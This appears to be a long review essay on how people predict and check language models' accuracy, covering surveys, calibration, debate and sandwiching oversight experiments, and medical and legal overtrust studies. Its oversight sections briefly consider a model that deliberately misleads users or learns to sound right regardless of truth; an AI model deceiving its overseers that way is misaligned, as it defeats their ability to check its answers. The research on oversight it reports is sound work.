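Most users never see a model's exam results, so they try a few questions and infer from the answers what else it can do. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* compares this to how we judge friends. If a friend is finicky about other people's grammar, we expect him to be good at constructing sentences, though we have never asked him to. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people make such guesses about language models and how often those guesses are right.

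### From one answer to the next

Vafa and his co-authors call the rule behind these guesses the human generalization function. After a person sees a model *f* answer a question *x*′, *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*) is the probability the person assigns to the model answering another question, *x*, correctly. The person's belief before seeing any answer is *b*(*x* | *f*), and the difference between the two probabilities is the effect of seeing the answer.

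The researchers collected examples through an online survey. Respondents read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to get it right. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks: the 57 subjects of MMLU and 22 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, whose makers chose problems that models did poorly on.

In a pilot, most randomly chosen pairs of questions changed nobody's estimate, which is sensible because a correct answer about a sitcom tells you little about arithmetic. To find more pairs that did change estimates, the researchers collected judgements in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and drew most of the next stage's pairs from its top predictions. They ended up with 18,972 judgements.

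The researchers then used BERT to model the human generalization function and tested it on 492 new pairs. The measure was AUC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a pair that changed people's estimates than to one that didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. BERT reached 0.81, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4 with ten examples in its prompt and 0.60 for a rule based only on whether the first answer was correct. People's guesses therefore follow regular patterns. One is that failures affect their estimates more than successes do; BERT's predicted chance of a changed estimate averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. One respondent explained a revision by writing that the model "had a problem with an easy question".

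### How a better model can do worse

A model that correctly answers every question another model does, plus some others, can't score lower on a fixed set of questions, but it can when people choose the questions. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with mathematics.

A hypothetical test has 300 questions, 100 each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, which students normally learn last. Model A gets all the arithmetic right and nothing else. Model B gets the arithmetic and multivariable calculus right but fails every single-variable question. Model A's user sees it fail at calculus and gives it only the arithmetic questions. Model B's user sees it solve a multivariable problem, assumes it can also do single-variable calculus, and gives it all 300 questions. A right answer earns 1 point, and a question the user doesn't give the model earns nothing.

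| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions given to the model | 100 | 300 |
| Right answers | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 100 |
| Total if each error costs 0.5 points | 100 | 150 |
| Total if each error costs 10 points | 100 | −800 |

B is the better choice when the penalty for an error is below 1 point, and A and B are equally good when it is exactly 1 point. Above that, B's user would have been better off with A. If she had known about the gap, she would have withheld the single-variable questions from B and scored 200 whatever the penalty.

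The penalty for an error also determines how sure a user should be before handing over a question. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, a correct answer earns one point and an error loses *c* points, the expected gain is *p* − (1 − *p*)*c*, which is positive only when *p* is above *c*/(1 + *c*). With *c* at 10, that threshold is about 91%. If B's user was 95% sure the model would get single-variable calculus right, her decision followed from her belief, but the belief was mistaken.

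Vafa and colleagues prove that a reversal like this is possible for any two models where one dominates the other, provided that the better one gets something wrong and the worse one gets something right. They suppose that users give the better model only a question it fails and the worse model only a question it can answer. Real users may not behave this way, so the proof doesn't show how often reversals happen.

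To find out, the researchers scored eight models. They used BERT to estimate people's belief *b* that a model would answer a question correctly, and set *y* to 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. The score for each question is

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

so a model earns credit when people trust its right answers and when they distrust its wrong ones, with *α* setting how much the wrong ones matter. The researchers averaged over 500 sampled pairs of questions and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1. With *α* at 1, which suits a user who hands over any question with a better than 50% chance of success, GPT-4 came first with 0.569. It was still first for users who want 90%. For users who want 99%, it came last with 0.379, and the best score, 0.392, went to Alpaca, a much weaker model.

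The difference in this last result is tiny, and it rests on estimated beliefs, since nobody in the study chose questions to give to GPT-4. The rescaling also removes most of the advantage of being wrong less often. When *α* is 99, almost all the weight falls on wrong answers, so the score is roughly the average distrust people would have felt towards those answers. For both models, people would have put the chance of success on those questions at a little over 60%. The finding is that people foresee GPT-4's errors no better than Alpaca's, and perhaps slightly worse. That is a problem for anyone who needs 99% reliability, but it doesn't show that they would lose more by using GPT-4.

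### Assuming that hard for people means hard for machines

B's user went wrong because she ranked the two kinds of calculus by how hard students find them. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people generally judge difficulty for a model this way, and call it human projection. If the same questions are hard for a model as for people, then failing an easy one is a very bad sign, because only a weak student would fail it, and solving a hard one is a very good sign.

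Dreyfuss and Raux studied these predictions using 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. A 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% of them right, against 67% for the adults who tried them, and it was no more likely to solve the problems people found easy than the ones they found hard. The researchers then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's performance and 222 to predict that of a randomly chosen person. Both groups expected less success on harder problems. The expected drop was about half as steep for ChatGPT, so people allowed for some difference between machines and humans, but accurate predictions would have shown no drop for ChatGPT. People also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after seeing it fail an easy problem than after seeing it fail a hard one.

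Projection can also lead people to trust a system too little. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents some mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. Other parents had rated the mistakes as equally useless, but some were misunderstandings that a person might have made and others were bizarre. For example, if a parent asked which car seat to buy, a reasonable mistake would be to explain where in the car to put the seat, and a bizarre one would be to recommend a baby food. Of the parents who saw the reasonable mistakes, 49% asked for a link to the chatbot afterwards, compared with 39% of those who saw the bizarre ones. Yet most of Dewey's answers were highly useful. A bizarre answer is weaker evidence that a chatbot is unreliable than it would be for a paediatrician.

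Human standards work better for judging humans than for judging models. In a small side experiment, Vafa and colleagues showed respondents a mix of human and model answers to chemistry and logic questions, without saying which were which. Respondents' confidence tracked other people's accuracy more closely than the models'.

How difficult people find a task is sometimes a good guide to whether a model will succeed at it. *SciPredict* (2026) asked more recent models to predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences, and had human experts rate how difficult and how feasible each prediction was. The models were more accurate on the questions that the experts considered easier and more feasible. On the simple puzzles of Humanity's First Exam, the relation was reversed. The reason may be that some experiments are hard for anyone to predict, because the outcome depends on things nobody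 knows, while counting overlapping objects is hard only for the models. A user who relies on human difficulty will therefore predict a model's success well in some fields and badly in others, and may not know which fields are which.

### What the model's own probabilities reveal

The probabilities a model assigns to possible answers also provide information about whether its answer is right, but users rarely see them. On a multiple-choice question, the model assigns a probability to each option, and researchers can treat the probability of the option it picks as its confidence. For an open question, they can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and use the probability it assigns to "true".

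Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared this confidence with users' confidence. They showed each of 301 participants 40 questions, with a model's answer and explanation for each, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was correct. The models were GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o.

The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. The participants scored 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. Those who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly did no better than the rest.

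On the multiple-choice questions, participants also thought the models were more accurate than they were. This may be partly because participants expected a more typical mix of questions. Steyvers and colleagues spread the questions roughly evenly over high and low levels of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 got only 55% of them right and PaLM 2 only 50%. But that wouldn't explain why participants could barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

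In a second experiment, the researchers varied the explanations. Some opened with "I am not sure", some with "I am somewhat sure" and some with "I am sure", and each kind came in a long version, a short version and a version that gave no reasons. Participants trusted answers more when the wording was more confident. They also trusted longer explanations more, though the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. If participants had been following the reasoning and looking for flaws, more of it should have helped. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, a 2025 study, points to a similar difficulty. Its 80 participants tried to identify which steps in a model's reasoning depended on which others, and all scored below 50%.

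Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if the wording always matched the model's confidence. They reanalysed their existing data, keeping only the judgements where the wording did match, such as those where the model's confidence was low and its answer included "I am not sure". In this subset, people estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

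Their own answers did not improve, though. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also had to choose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is of little use to someone who has no better answer and can't look one up.

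Wording that matches a model's confidence can also be only as reliable as the measure of that confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average AUC of 0.79 for one of the better measurement methods, across 30 combinations of model and task. In its example of the practical effect, a model that withheld enough doubtful answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5% would also withhold more than half of its correct answers. Asking a model to rate its own confidence may work even less well. In *SciPredict*, the models' confidence ratings failed to separate right predictions from wrong ones, and the experts' difficulty ratings were a better guide.

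Steyvers and colleagues offer two guesses, which they did not test, about why models sound more confident than their own probabilities warrant. Reinforcement learning from human feedback may encourage long, detailed explanations because raters like them. Also, once a model has written down an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it.

### Length, references and labels

People who assess answers carefully can be swayed by length too. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), three academic researchers evaluated answers from four chatbots over three rounds, without knowing which chatbot had written each answer. They tended to reward long answers and long lists of references, often without checking whether the references were relevant. When asked about bus passengers' rights after a delay, Gemini wrote 1,551 words and LeChat wrote 386, and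 Oliveira and colleagues judged that the extra words added little of value. In another case, Gemini correctly said that a UNESCO charter on AI education did not exist, then listed changes the charter had supposedly made. None of the evaluators remarked on the contradiction.

With three evaluators and no control over answer length, a study like this can't show that length caused the higher ratings. The longer answers may also have been better in ways the analysts discounted. But Steyvers and colleagues varied length while holding the answer fixed, and found the same preference. Oliveira and colleagues add evidence that the preference can persist even when evaluators use detailed scoring forms. Their evaluators had separate criteria for correctness, depth, relevance and so on, but kept confusing them and seemed to score by an overall impression.

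People's judgement also depends on what they have heard about models in general. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 people to watch one of three short videos or none. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they produce text, another presented them as tools, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own. Participants then rated how far models have 40 mental capacities, such as "understanding how others are feeling". Those who watched the companion video gave higher ratings than the other groups, while the machine and tool videos made no difference.

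A second experiment, run nine months later with 604 people, produced the same result. It also tested whether people relied on a model's answers to factual questions. People who watched the machine video were less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. So five minutes of description can change what people think a model is and how critically they read its answers, but the two effects came from different videos. The experiments don't show that people who credit a model with more of a mind also trust its answers more.

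Research on irony tests more directly when people think a machine has understood. People usually assume that someone who says "lovely weather" in a downpour is joking. *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* reports a 2025 experiment in which 59 people interpreted replies that did not fit the conversation. About half were told that the replies came from an AI. That group attributed the odd reply to a misunderstanding 455 times, compared with 177 times in the group that believed a person was speaking. This fits Searle's prediction that people would attribute a mind to a robot only until they learned about its program.

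None of these experiments asked people whether a model had understood a question and then checked whether their judgement predicted the model's next answer. Doing so would be the most useful test of the judgement people actually make.

### Whether people get better with practice

These problems might matter less if people learned from experience, but early evidence suggested that such learning was limited. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI system's different abilities to be correlated even after seeing that they weren't, and never formed a full picture of its strengths and weaknesses.

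Dreyfuss and Raux's results were more hopeful, because most participants learned which problems to give the AI. The 117 participants chose whether a person or an AI should attempt each of 60 mathematics problems, and after each choice they saw whether the attempt succeeded. People solved 78% of the half that were easy for them and only 23% of the half that were hard, while the AI solved 66% of each half. The best policy was therefore to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. Among participants whose AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55% settled on this policy at the end, compared with 73% of those whose AI was an anonymous "black box". The most common mistake was to give the AI every problem, which 34% of the first group and 15% of the second did.

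Both groups did much better than the 25% expected from choosing at random among the four possible policies. But a participant who divided the 30 easy problems evenly would have seen only 15 attempts by people and 15 by the AI, and with so few, chance can easily hide a difference between 78% and 66%. Even somebody with no prejudices about AI would often have chosen the wrong policy. Chance doesn't explain the difference between the groups, though, which suggests that people find it harder to learn what a system can do when it is made to seem human.

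Teaching may work better than trial and error. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of 20 MMLU questions. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting where the model would fail, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations). People without graduate training in computer science improved the most.

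This is the best evidence so far against the pessimistic view, but the study was small. The participants were doctoral students and their friends, and no comparison group answered the questions twice without the lessons. Participants' predictions also got worse in four subject areas. For questions about moral scenarios, the share of correct predictions fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because people applied the descriptions to questions they didn't fit.

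Mozannar and colleagues had earlier used the same descriptions and found that they did not improve the answers people gave with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues think this was the wrong thing to measure, because a person may know that the model is likely to be wrong and still not know the answer. The participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment were in the same position.

Lessons like these work only if a model's errors fall into groups, and better models may have fewer such groups. Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill they required and looked for skills where a model failed at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, while GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. The errors of the best 2026 models in Humanity's First Exam were even more scattered, often affecting only one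 of a question's four versions. People can learn a rule such as "Don't use it for linear equations", but no such rule would cover those errors, so users would have to check the answers to find them.

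## Non-experts checking a model's answers in law, surgery and an unfamiliar language

A person who checks a model's answer often knows less about the subject than the model does. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let weaker judges assess the work of more capable systems. Such methods are hard to test because nobody can check a judge's verdict on a question that nobody can answer. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem with a design called sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed a year earlier.

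### Sandwiching a model between novices and experts

In a sandwiching experiment, researchers pick a task that the model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Cotra's example is medical advice. People with no medical training would try to get only sound advice from a model trained on both medical research and a great deal of nonsense about medicine. They could question it however they liked but could not consult doctors or the medical literature. Doctors would then score the advice. If a method of questioning worked in many such experiments, people would have some reason to rely on it where no expert can score the answers.

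Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version with an Anthropic chatbot. The questions already had answer keys, so no experts took part. Four people answered 100 multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU with the chatbot's help, then 100 different ones without it. Another four did the same with questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. They had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story.

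| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |

Both groups beat the model by about ten points, and their notes suggest that they actually checked its answers. They asked the chatbot for individual facts before asking for help with the whole question, so that its answer would not sway them. They turned each option into a separate true-or-false question and reset the conversation between questions to see whether it contradicted itself. They came to trust its facts more than its arithmetic or its long arguments.

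The experiment was small, though. Each group started with five people, but one person in each scored higher alone (84% and 89%) than the model did. Bowman and colleagues excluded those two because the design calls for people who know less than the model. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which people don't get when they rely on a model in practice, although participants' scores barely improved over time. They were also overconfident. On the exam questions where their pooled votes reached the maximum confidence of 99%, the pooled answer was right 81% of the time.

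### Sixteen hours of research each

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested whether people who knew almost nothing about a subject could improve on a model's answers. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language that hardly anyone speaks. One Lojban question offered two translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" that differed in a single word, *klaku* or *krixa*. Experts wrote or reworked the questions so that nobody could find an answer by typing the question into a search engine. GPT-4 had answered 36 of the questions correctly and 12 wrongly.

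For each question, participants first gave a probability for each option. They then read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and gave their probabilities again. After about 20 minutes of online research, without using any other AI system, they gave their probabilities a third time. About half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For the funeral sentence, GPT-4 suggested looking up both Lojban words.

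Participants with this guidance got 73% right and those without it got 74%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Someone who accepted every one of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75% and saved 16 hours of research. On average, participants must have abandoned right answers about as often as they corrected wrong ones, or slightly more often. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 earlier experiments, which similarly found that when the AI was better than the person, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone.

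The questions could be researched. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of the same paper, also describes ten people who answered them using only web searches, without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment, and another two scored 50% and 58%. This group was too small, and not randomly assigned, so its results can't show that GPT-4's answers held good researchers back, but that possibility is worth testing.

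### Why research raised confidence in wrong answers

Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers as they searched, including the 12 that were wrong, even though the research was supposed to expose its mistakes. Many said they had found nothing to contradict the answers. One had seen no information "which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that it must be correct. Another still didn't understand the legal question after researching it, and leaned towards GPT-4 because "more often than not, AI is correct".

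Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. Finding no objection to an answer supports it only if the search would probably have turned one up had the answer been wrong. People who judged this correctly would, on average, lose confidence in wrong answers as they searched, but these participants became more confident, so they overrated their own research. Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but the questions GPT-4 got wrong may also be ones where the easiest material to find online is misleading, which could have misled someone with no prior belief as well. The experiment can't easily separate these two explanations.

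Participants moved less towards GPT-4's wrong answers than towards its right ones. The odds they gave its answer grew by a factor about twice as large when it was right. So they had some ability to tell which answers were wrong, yet their scores didn't rise above 75%.

Overruling a model with a good record is unlikely to improve accuracy unless the evidence against its answer is strong. If GPT-4 is right 75% of the time, the odds that any one answer is right start at 3 to 1. Rejecting the answer makes sense only if the evidence is more than three times as likely to turn up when the answer is wrong as when it is right. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the evidence has to be more than 19 times as likely. A lay person who spends 20 minutes on a legal website will seldom find evidence strong enough to justify rejecting the answer, and will find it less often as the model improves.

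The guidance might have helped more if GPT-4 had suggested better questions. For the 12 wrong answers, experts thought that only 39% of its questions would steer a non-expert towards the truth, rising to 55% for those it had marked as high priority. Participants who followed the other questions spent their time confirming details that were not in doubt. In the first of two waves of recruitment, people with guidance did slightly worse than those without. This did not happen in the second wave, which paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that people who checked facts with an AI assistant tended to rely too much on its verdict when they also saw its evidence and reasoning, or its confidence.

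### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

If questioning a model and researching its claims add so little, Bowman's ten-point gain needs another explanation. Recchia and colleagues looked for one in the transcripts. On the exam questions, participants had sent the chatbot an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong, and they did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared when Bowman's team repeated the experiment with a stronger model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants often answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model, accepting its answer without assessing it.

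This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone. Suppose a woman knows the answers to 40% of the questions and defers on the other 60% to a model that is right 75% of the time. If the model is equally accurate on the questions she knows and the ones she doesn't, she scores 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 85%, ten points above the model, without assessing any of its answers. Alone, guessing at what she didn't know, she would have scored 70% on two-option questions and 55% on four-option ones.

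In general, if she knows a share *k* of the answers and the model is right with probability *m*, she scores *k* + (1 − *k*)*m*. That is *k*(1 − *m*) more than the model scores by itself. With *k* at 40%, the gain shrinks quickly as the model improves:

| Model alone | Person who defers when unsure | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 85% | 10 |
| 90% | 94% | 4 |
| 95% | 97% | 2 |
| 99% | 99.4% | 0.4 |

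The non-expert's knowledge helps only where the model is wrong, and a better model leaves her fewer mistakes to correct. The remaining errors are all in answers she accepted without assessing them. Real gains will usually be smaller than those in the table because people and models tend to know the same easy things, and she can't improve the answers if the model already gets right everything she knows.

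The same arithmetic fits Bowman's exam results quite well. People who score 57% on four-option questions might know 43% of the answers and guess the rest. The chatbot alone scored between 57% and 66%, depending on how the researchers prompted it. If people deferred to it whenever they would otherwise have guessed, they would score between 76% and 80%, and participants got 75%. The whole gain could therefore have come from deference, although this is a rough estimate. If participants and the chatbot knew many of the same answers, deference would have added less, and more of the gain could have come from cross-examination.

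The message counts are weaker evidence than they seem, because people ask more about hard questions and get more of them wrong, whether or not asking helps. Recchia and colleagues accept that the strategy also doesn't explain the gain on the story questions, since nobody could know those answers in advance. On those questions, the number of messages made no difference to accuracy. Participants asked the chatbot for quotations and then looked for them in the text, which is a real check that can be done in five minutes.

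### Hearing two sides

Recchia and colleagues got their most hopeful result in a smaller, earlier experiment. They gave 192 people four questions each on the same subjects and let them chat with GPT-3.5, which had previously got three of each person's four questions right. Half of the people first read two arguments the model had written, one for each option. They scored 73%, while those who didn't read the arguments scored 69%, significantly below the model's 75%. The improvement came on the questions the model had got wrong.

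Across both halves, participants corrected 72 of GPT-3.5's 192 wrong answers, but the overall score implies that they also replaced about 100 of its 576 right answers with wrong ones. In 20 of the 72 corrections, the model gave the right answer this time. In 40, participants caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Recchia and colleagues point out that catching contradictions will not work on a model that makes consistent mistakes or competently deceives its user.

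Reading an argument for each side is a very short version of debate, a method Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than either decides between them. The hope is that a lie is harder to keep up than to refute, because each model has an incentive to point out what the other leaves out.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested debate with human debaters, most of them from New York University's debating team. The questions were about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Judges could see only the short quotations that debaters chose to reveal, which the software marked as genuine. Judges got 84% of the questions right after a debate, and 74% when they instead questioned a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the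 time. In about half of their mistakes with a single adviser, the adviser was arguing for the wrong answer and the judge failed to draw out the key evidence, which an opponent in a debate would have had a reason to quote.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the advantage of debate disappeared (78% with debate, 80% with a single adviser). GPT-4 quoted less of the story than people did and often repeated itself. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. When GPT-4 argued alone for the wrong option, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 60% when a person argued alone for it.

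Only a few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that debate between models could help judges answer correctly. They used a stronger version of GPT-4 and kept the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument. On similar story questions, human judges scored 88% with debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help. In a separate test with models as judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate, as one would expect if the opposing debater is checking the arguments.

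In both experiments, the judges' only disadvantage was that they hadn't read the story. They started without an opinion, which left little room for confirmation bias, and they could trust the quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right. A dispute about surgery may depend on knowledge that no short quotation can convey.

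### Judges who already have an opinion

Two later experiments chose judges who already had beliefs about the topic. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. Debates between two copies of GPT-4o raised their accuracy from 63% to 70%. With a single adviser, again wrong half the time, accuracy stayed about the same, going from 61% to 60%. It fell most among people with mainstream views, from 63% to 56%. When these people ended up wrong, their confidence also rose more than that of people who ended up wrong after a debate.

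*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and 507 human participants. The topics were little-known scientific and technical developments. About half of the participants began with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed, which made them likely to choose the wrong one of two more specific statements. Reading a debate about those statements raised accuracy from 41% to 58%. Questioning a single adviser barely changed accuracy, which went from 51% to 49%.

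The gain of 16 points overstates how well the judges did. They started below 50%, so some would have improved just by doubting their first answer and guessing. The group had only about 90 people, and 58% is not clearly better than chance. Better support comes from two other groups, who read the same kind of debate and then discussed it. After the reading, their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% and from 50% to 54%, although neither rise was statistically significant on its own. The discussions added little, but pooling separate judgements helped. Carro and colleagues combined the judges' answers into group votes weighted by confidence, and these were right 46% of the time before the debates and 65% after. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, and no outside experts checked them.

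Debate seems to help human judges somewhat, even when they start with the wrong idea, but the benefit varies a great deal. It worked best when the debaters could quote from a text that settled the question. Debates may also get harder to judge as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of four oversight methods in which debate did best, but all four succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

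### Which comparison matters

Debate beat a single adviser in most of these experiments, while Recchia's participants failed to beat GPT-4. Much of the difference comes from what each was compared with. The debate researchers assigned the single adviser the wrong side half the time, so a judge who always deferred to it would score 50%. In Recchia's main experiment, GPT-4 chose its own answers, and a judge who always deferred to it would score 75%.

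Rahman and colleagues' figures show how much the result depends on how often the adviser is right. Their judges ended up right 84% of the time when the single adviser argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it argued for a falsehood, an average of 60%. If the adviser had been right 90% of the time and the judges had responded the same way, they would have scored 79%, compared with the 70% they reached with debate. The two methods would score the same if the adviser were right about 70% of the time. Judges who knew that the adviser was usually right would probably follow it more often, which would raise their score further. Khan and colleagues' results also suggest that relying on a usually correct adviser can work better than debate. A model that had read the story answered 92.5% of the questions correctly alone, while human judges of a debate between models that had read it got 88%.

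An adviser that is wrong half the time is still a sensible comparison for some purposes. Michael and colleagues meant it as a worst case for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which can teach a model to sound right whether or not it is. If a model might be misleading its users on purpose, its good record on other questions is little protection, and a method that works against an unreliable adviser is worth having even if it lowers accuracy by a few points the rest of the time. But for someone who consults a mostly honest and accurate model, a method of checking has to do better than simply believing the model.

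Accuracy alone also understates the value of checking, because a judge who always defers never finds an error. Even judges who can't tell which answer is right may be able to spot the ones that need an expert. In Khan and colleagues' debates, people were at least 75% confident in 65% of their judgements, and 94% of those were right. A hospital or law firm could send the less confident judgements to a specialist. This would have worked less well with Recchia's participants, because research made them more confident in wrong answers too.

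Recchia and colleagues say their results reveal little about scalable oversight in general. They tested two simple forms of help on two-option questions, with lay judges and research guidance of middling quality, and did not test a full debate. But they knew of no published experiment in which human judges using any such method had done better than judges who were simply shown the answer a leading model had chosen for itself. Rahman's and Carro's experiments don't fill that gap, because in both the researchers chose which side the single adviser argued. Recchia and colleagues also recommend showing judges the model's own answer before a debate, since people who check a model's work usually know what it said.

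## Patients, doctors and lawyers who relied on a model's answers

People in the checking experiments who believed a wrong answer lost at most a bonus. Patients, doctors and lawyers have more at stake. They can overtrust a model by relying on a wrong answer, or undertrust it by rejecting, or never asking for, a right one. A rule that reduces one error can easily increase the other, so it matters how much harm each does.

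### Patients reading medical advice

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer questions from the public. Each question already had a doctor's answer, and the researchers had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, write another. Four physicians then judged whether each of the model's answers was accurate, choosing yes, maybe or no. Combining their votes, the researchers classed 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy.

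In the main experiment, 96 people without medical expertise each rated ten answers from a pool of 90. Doctors had written 30 of the answers in the pool, and the model had written 30 accurate ones and 30 inaccurate ones. Nobody told the participants whether a doctor or the model had written an answer.

| | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
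| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Participants rated inaccurate AI answers slightly lower than accurate ones, so they may have noticed a difference, but this would not have helped them much. If 44% of a model's answers are inaccurate, as in the full set of 150, and a reader discards every answer that seems invalid to her, about 42% of the answers she keeps will still be inaccurate.

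Some of the "inaccurate" answers were probably only vague or incomplete, though, because the scoring rule put an answer with three votes of "maybe" and one "yes" in the low group. The doctors' answers were also hasty. One, about taping an athlete's fingers, includes the advice "Make sure the tape doesnt roll up on itself", and participants found the doctors harder to understand than the model. They therefore probably preferred the model partly because its prose was fluent.

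In one example, somebody asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. A doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by putting in a drainage tube. GPT-3 wrote that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". GPT-3's answer may well sound more careful to a patient, and only somebody who knows where the air comes from can see that it doesn't address the cause.

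Six physicians who didn't know the source of the answers rated the model's and the doctors' about equally for accuracy. Three who did know rated the model's significantly lower. Those three had originally rated the AI answers on their own, as a test of accuracy, which may have made them stricter, but their ratings could also reflect prejudice against machines.

### Doctors given flawed advice

A doctor can usually tell a good diagnosis from a bad one and should be harder to mislead. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers tested this with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half the physicians,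 the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted the model.

Three physicians scored each participant's reasoning without knowing which group the participant was in. The group given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and the group given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 20. The group given sound advice got the single most likely diagnosis right 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the group given flawed advice.

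These averages understate the effect of a planted error, because half of the flawed group's recommendations were sound. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, a 14-point drop across all six means a drop of about 28 points on the altered ones. That is a large effect for people who had just spent 20 hours learning to expect such errors.

The trial doesn't show that the physicians would have done better without the model, because it had no group working unaided. The model was also wrong in half its cases, which makes it much worse than the ones doctors use. If a model made errors of this kind in one case out of twenty, with a loss of 28 points each time, the average loss would be 1.4 points. Good advice in the other nineteen cases could easily make up for that, but the patient in the twentieth would still get a worse diagnosis than he might have had.

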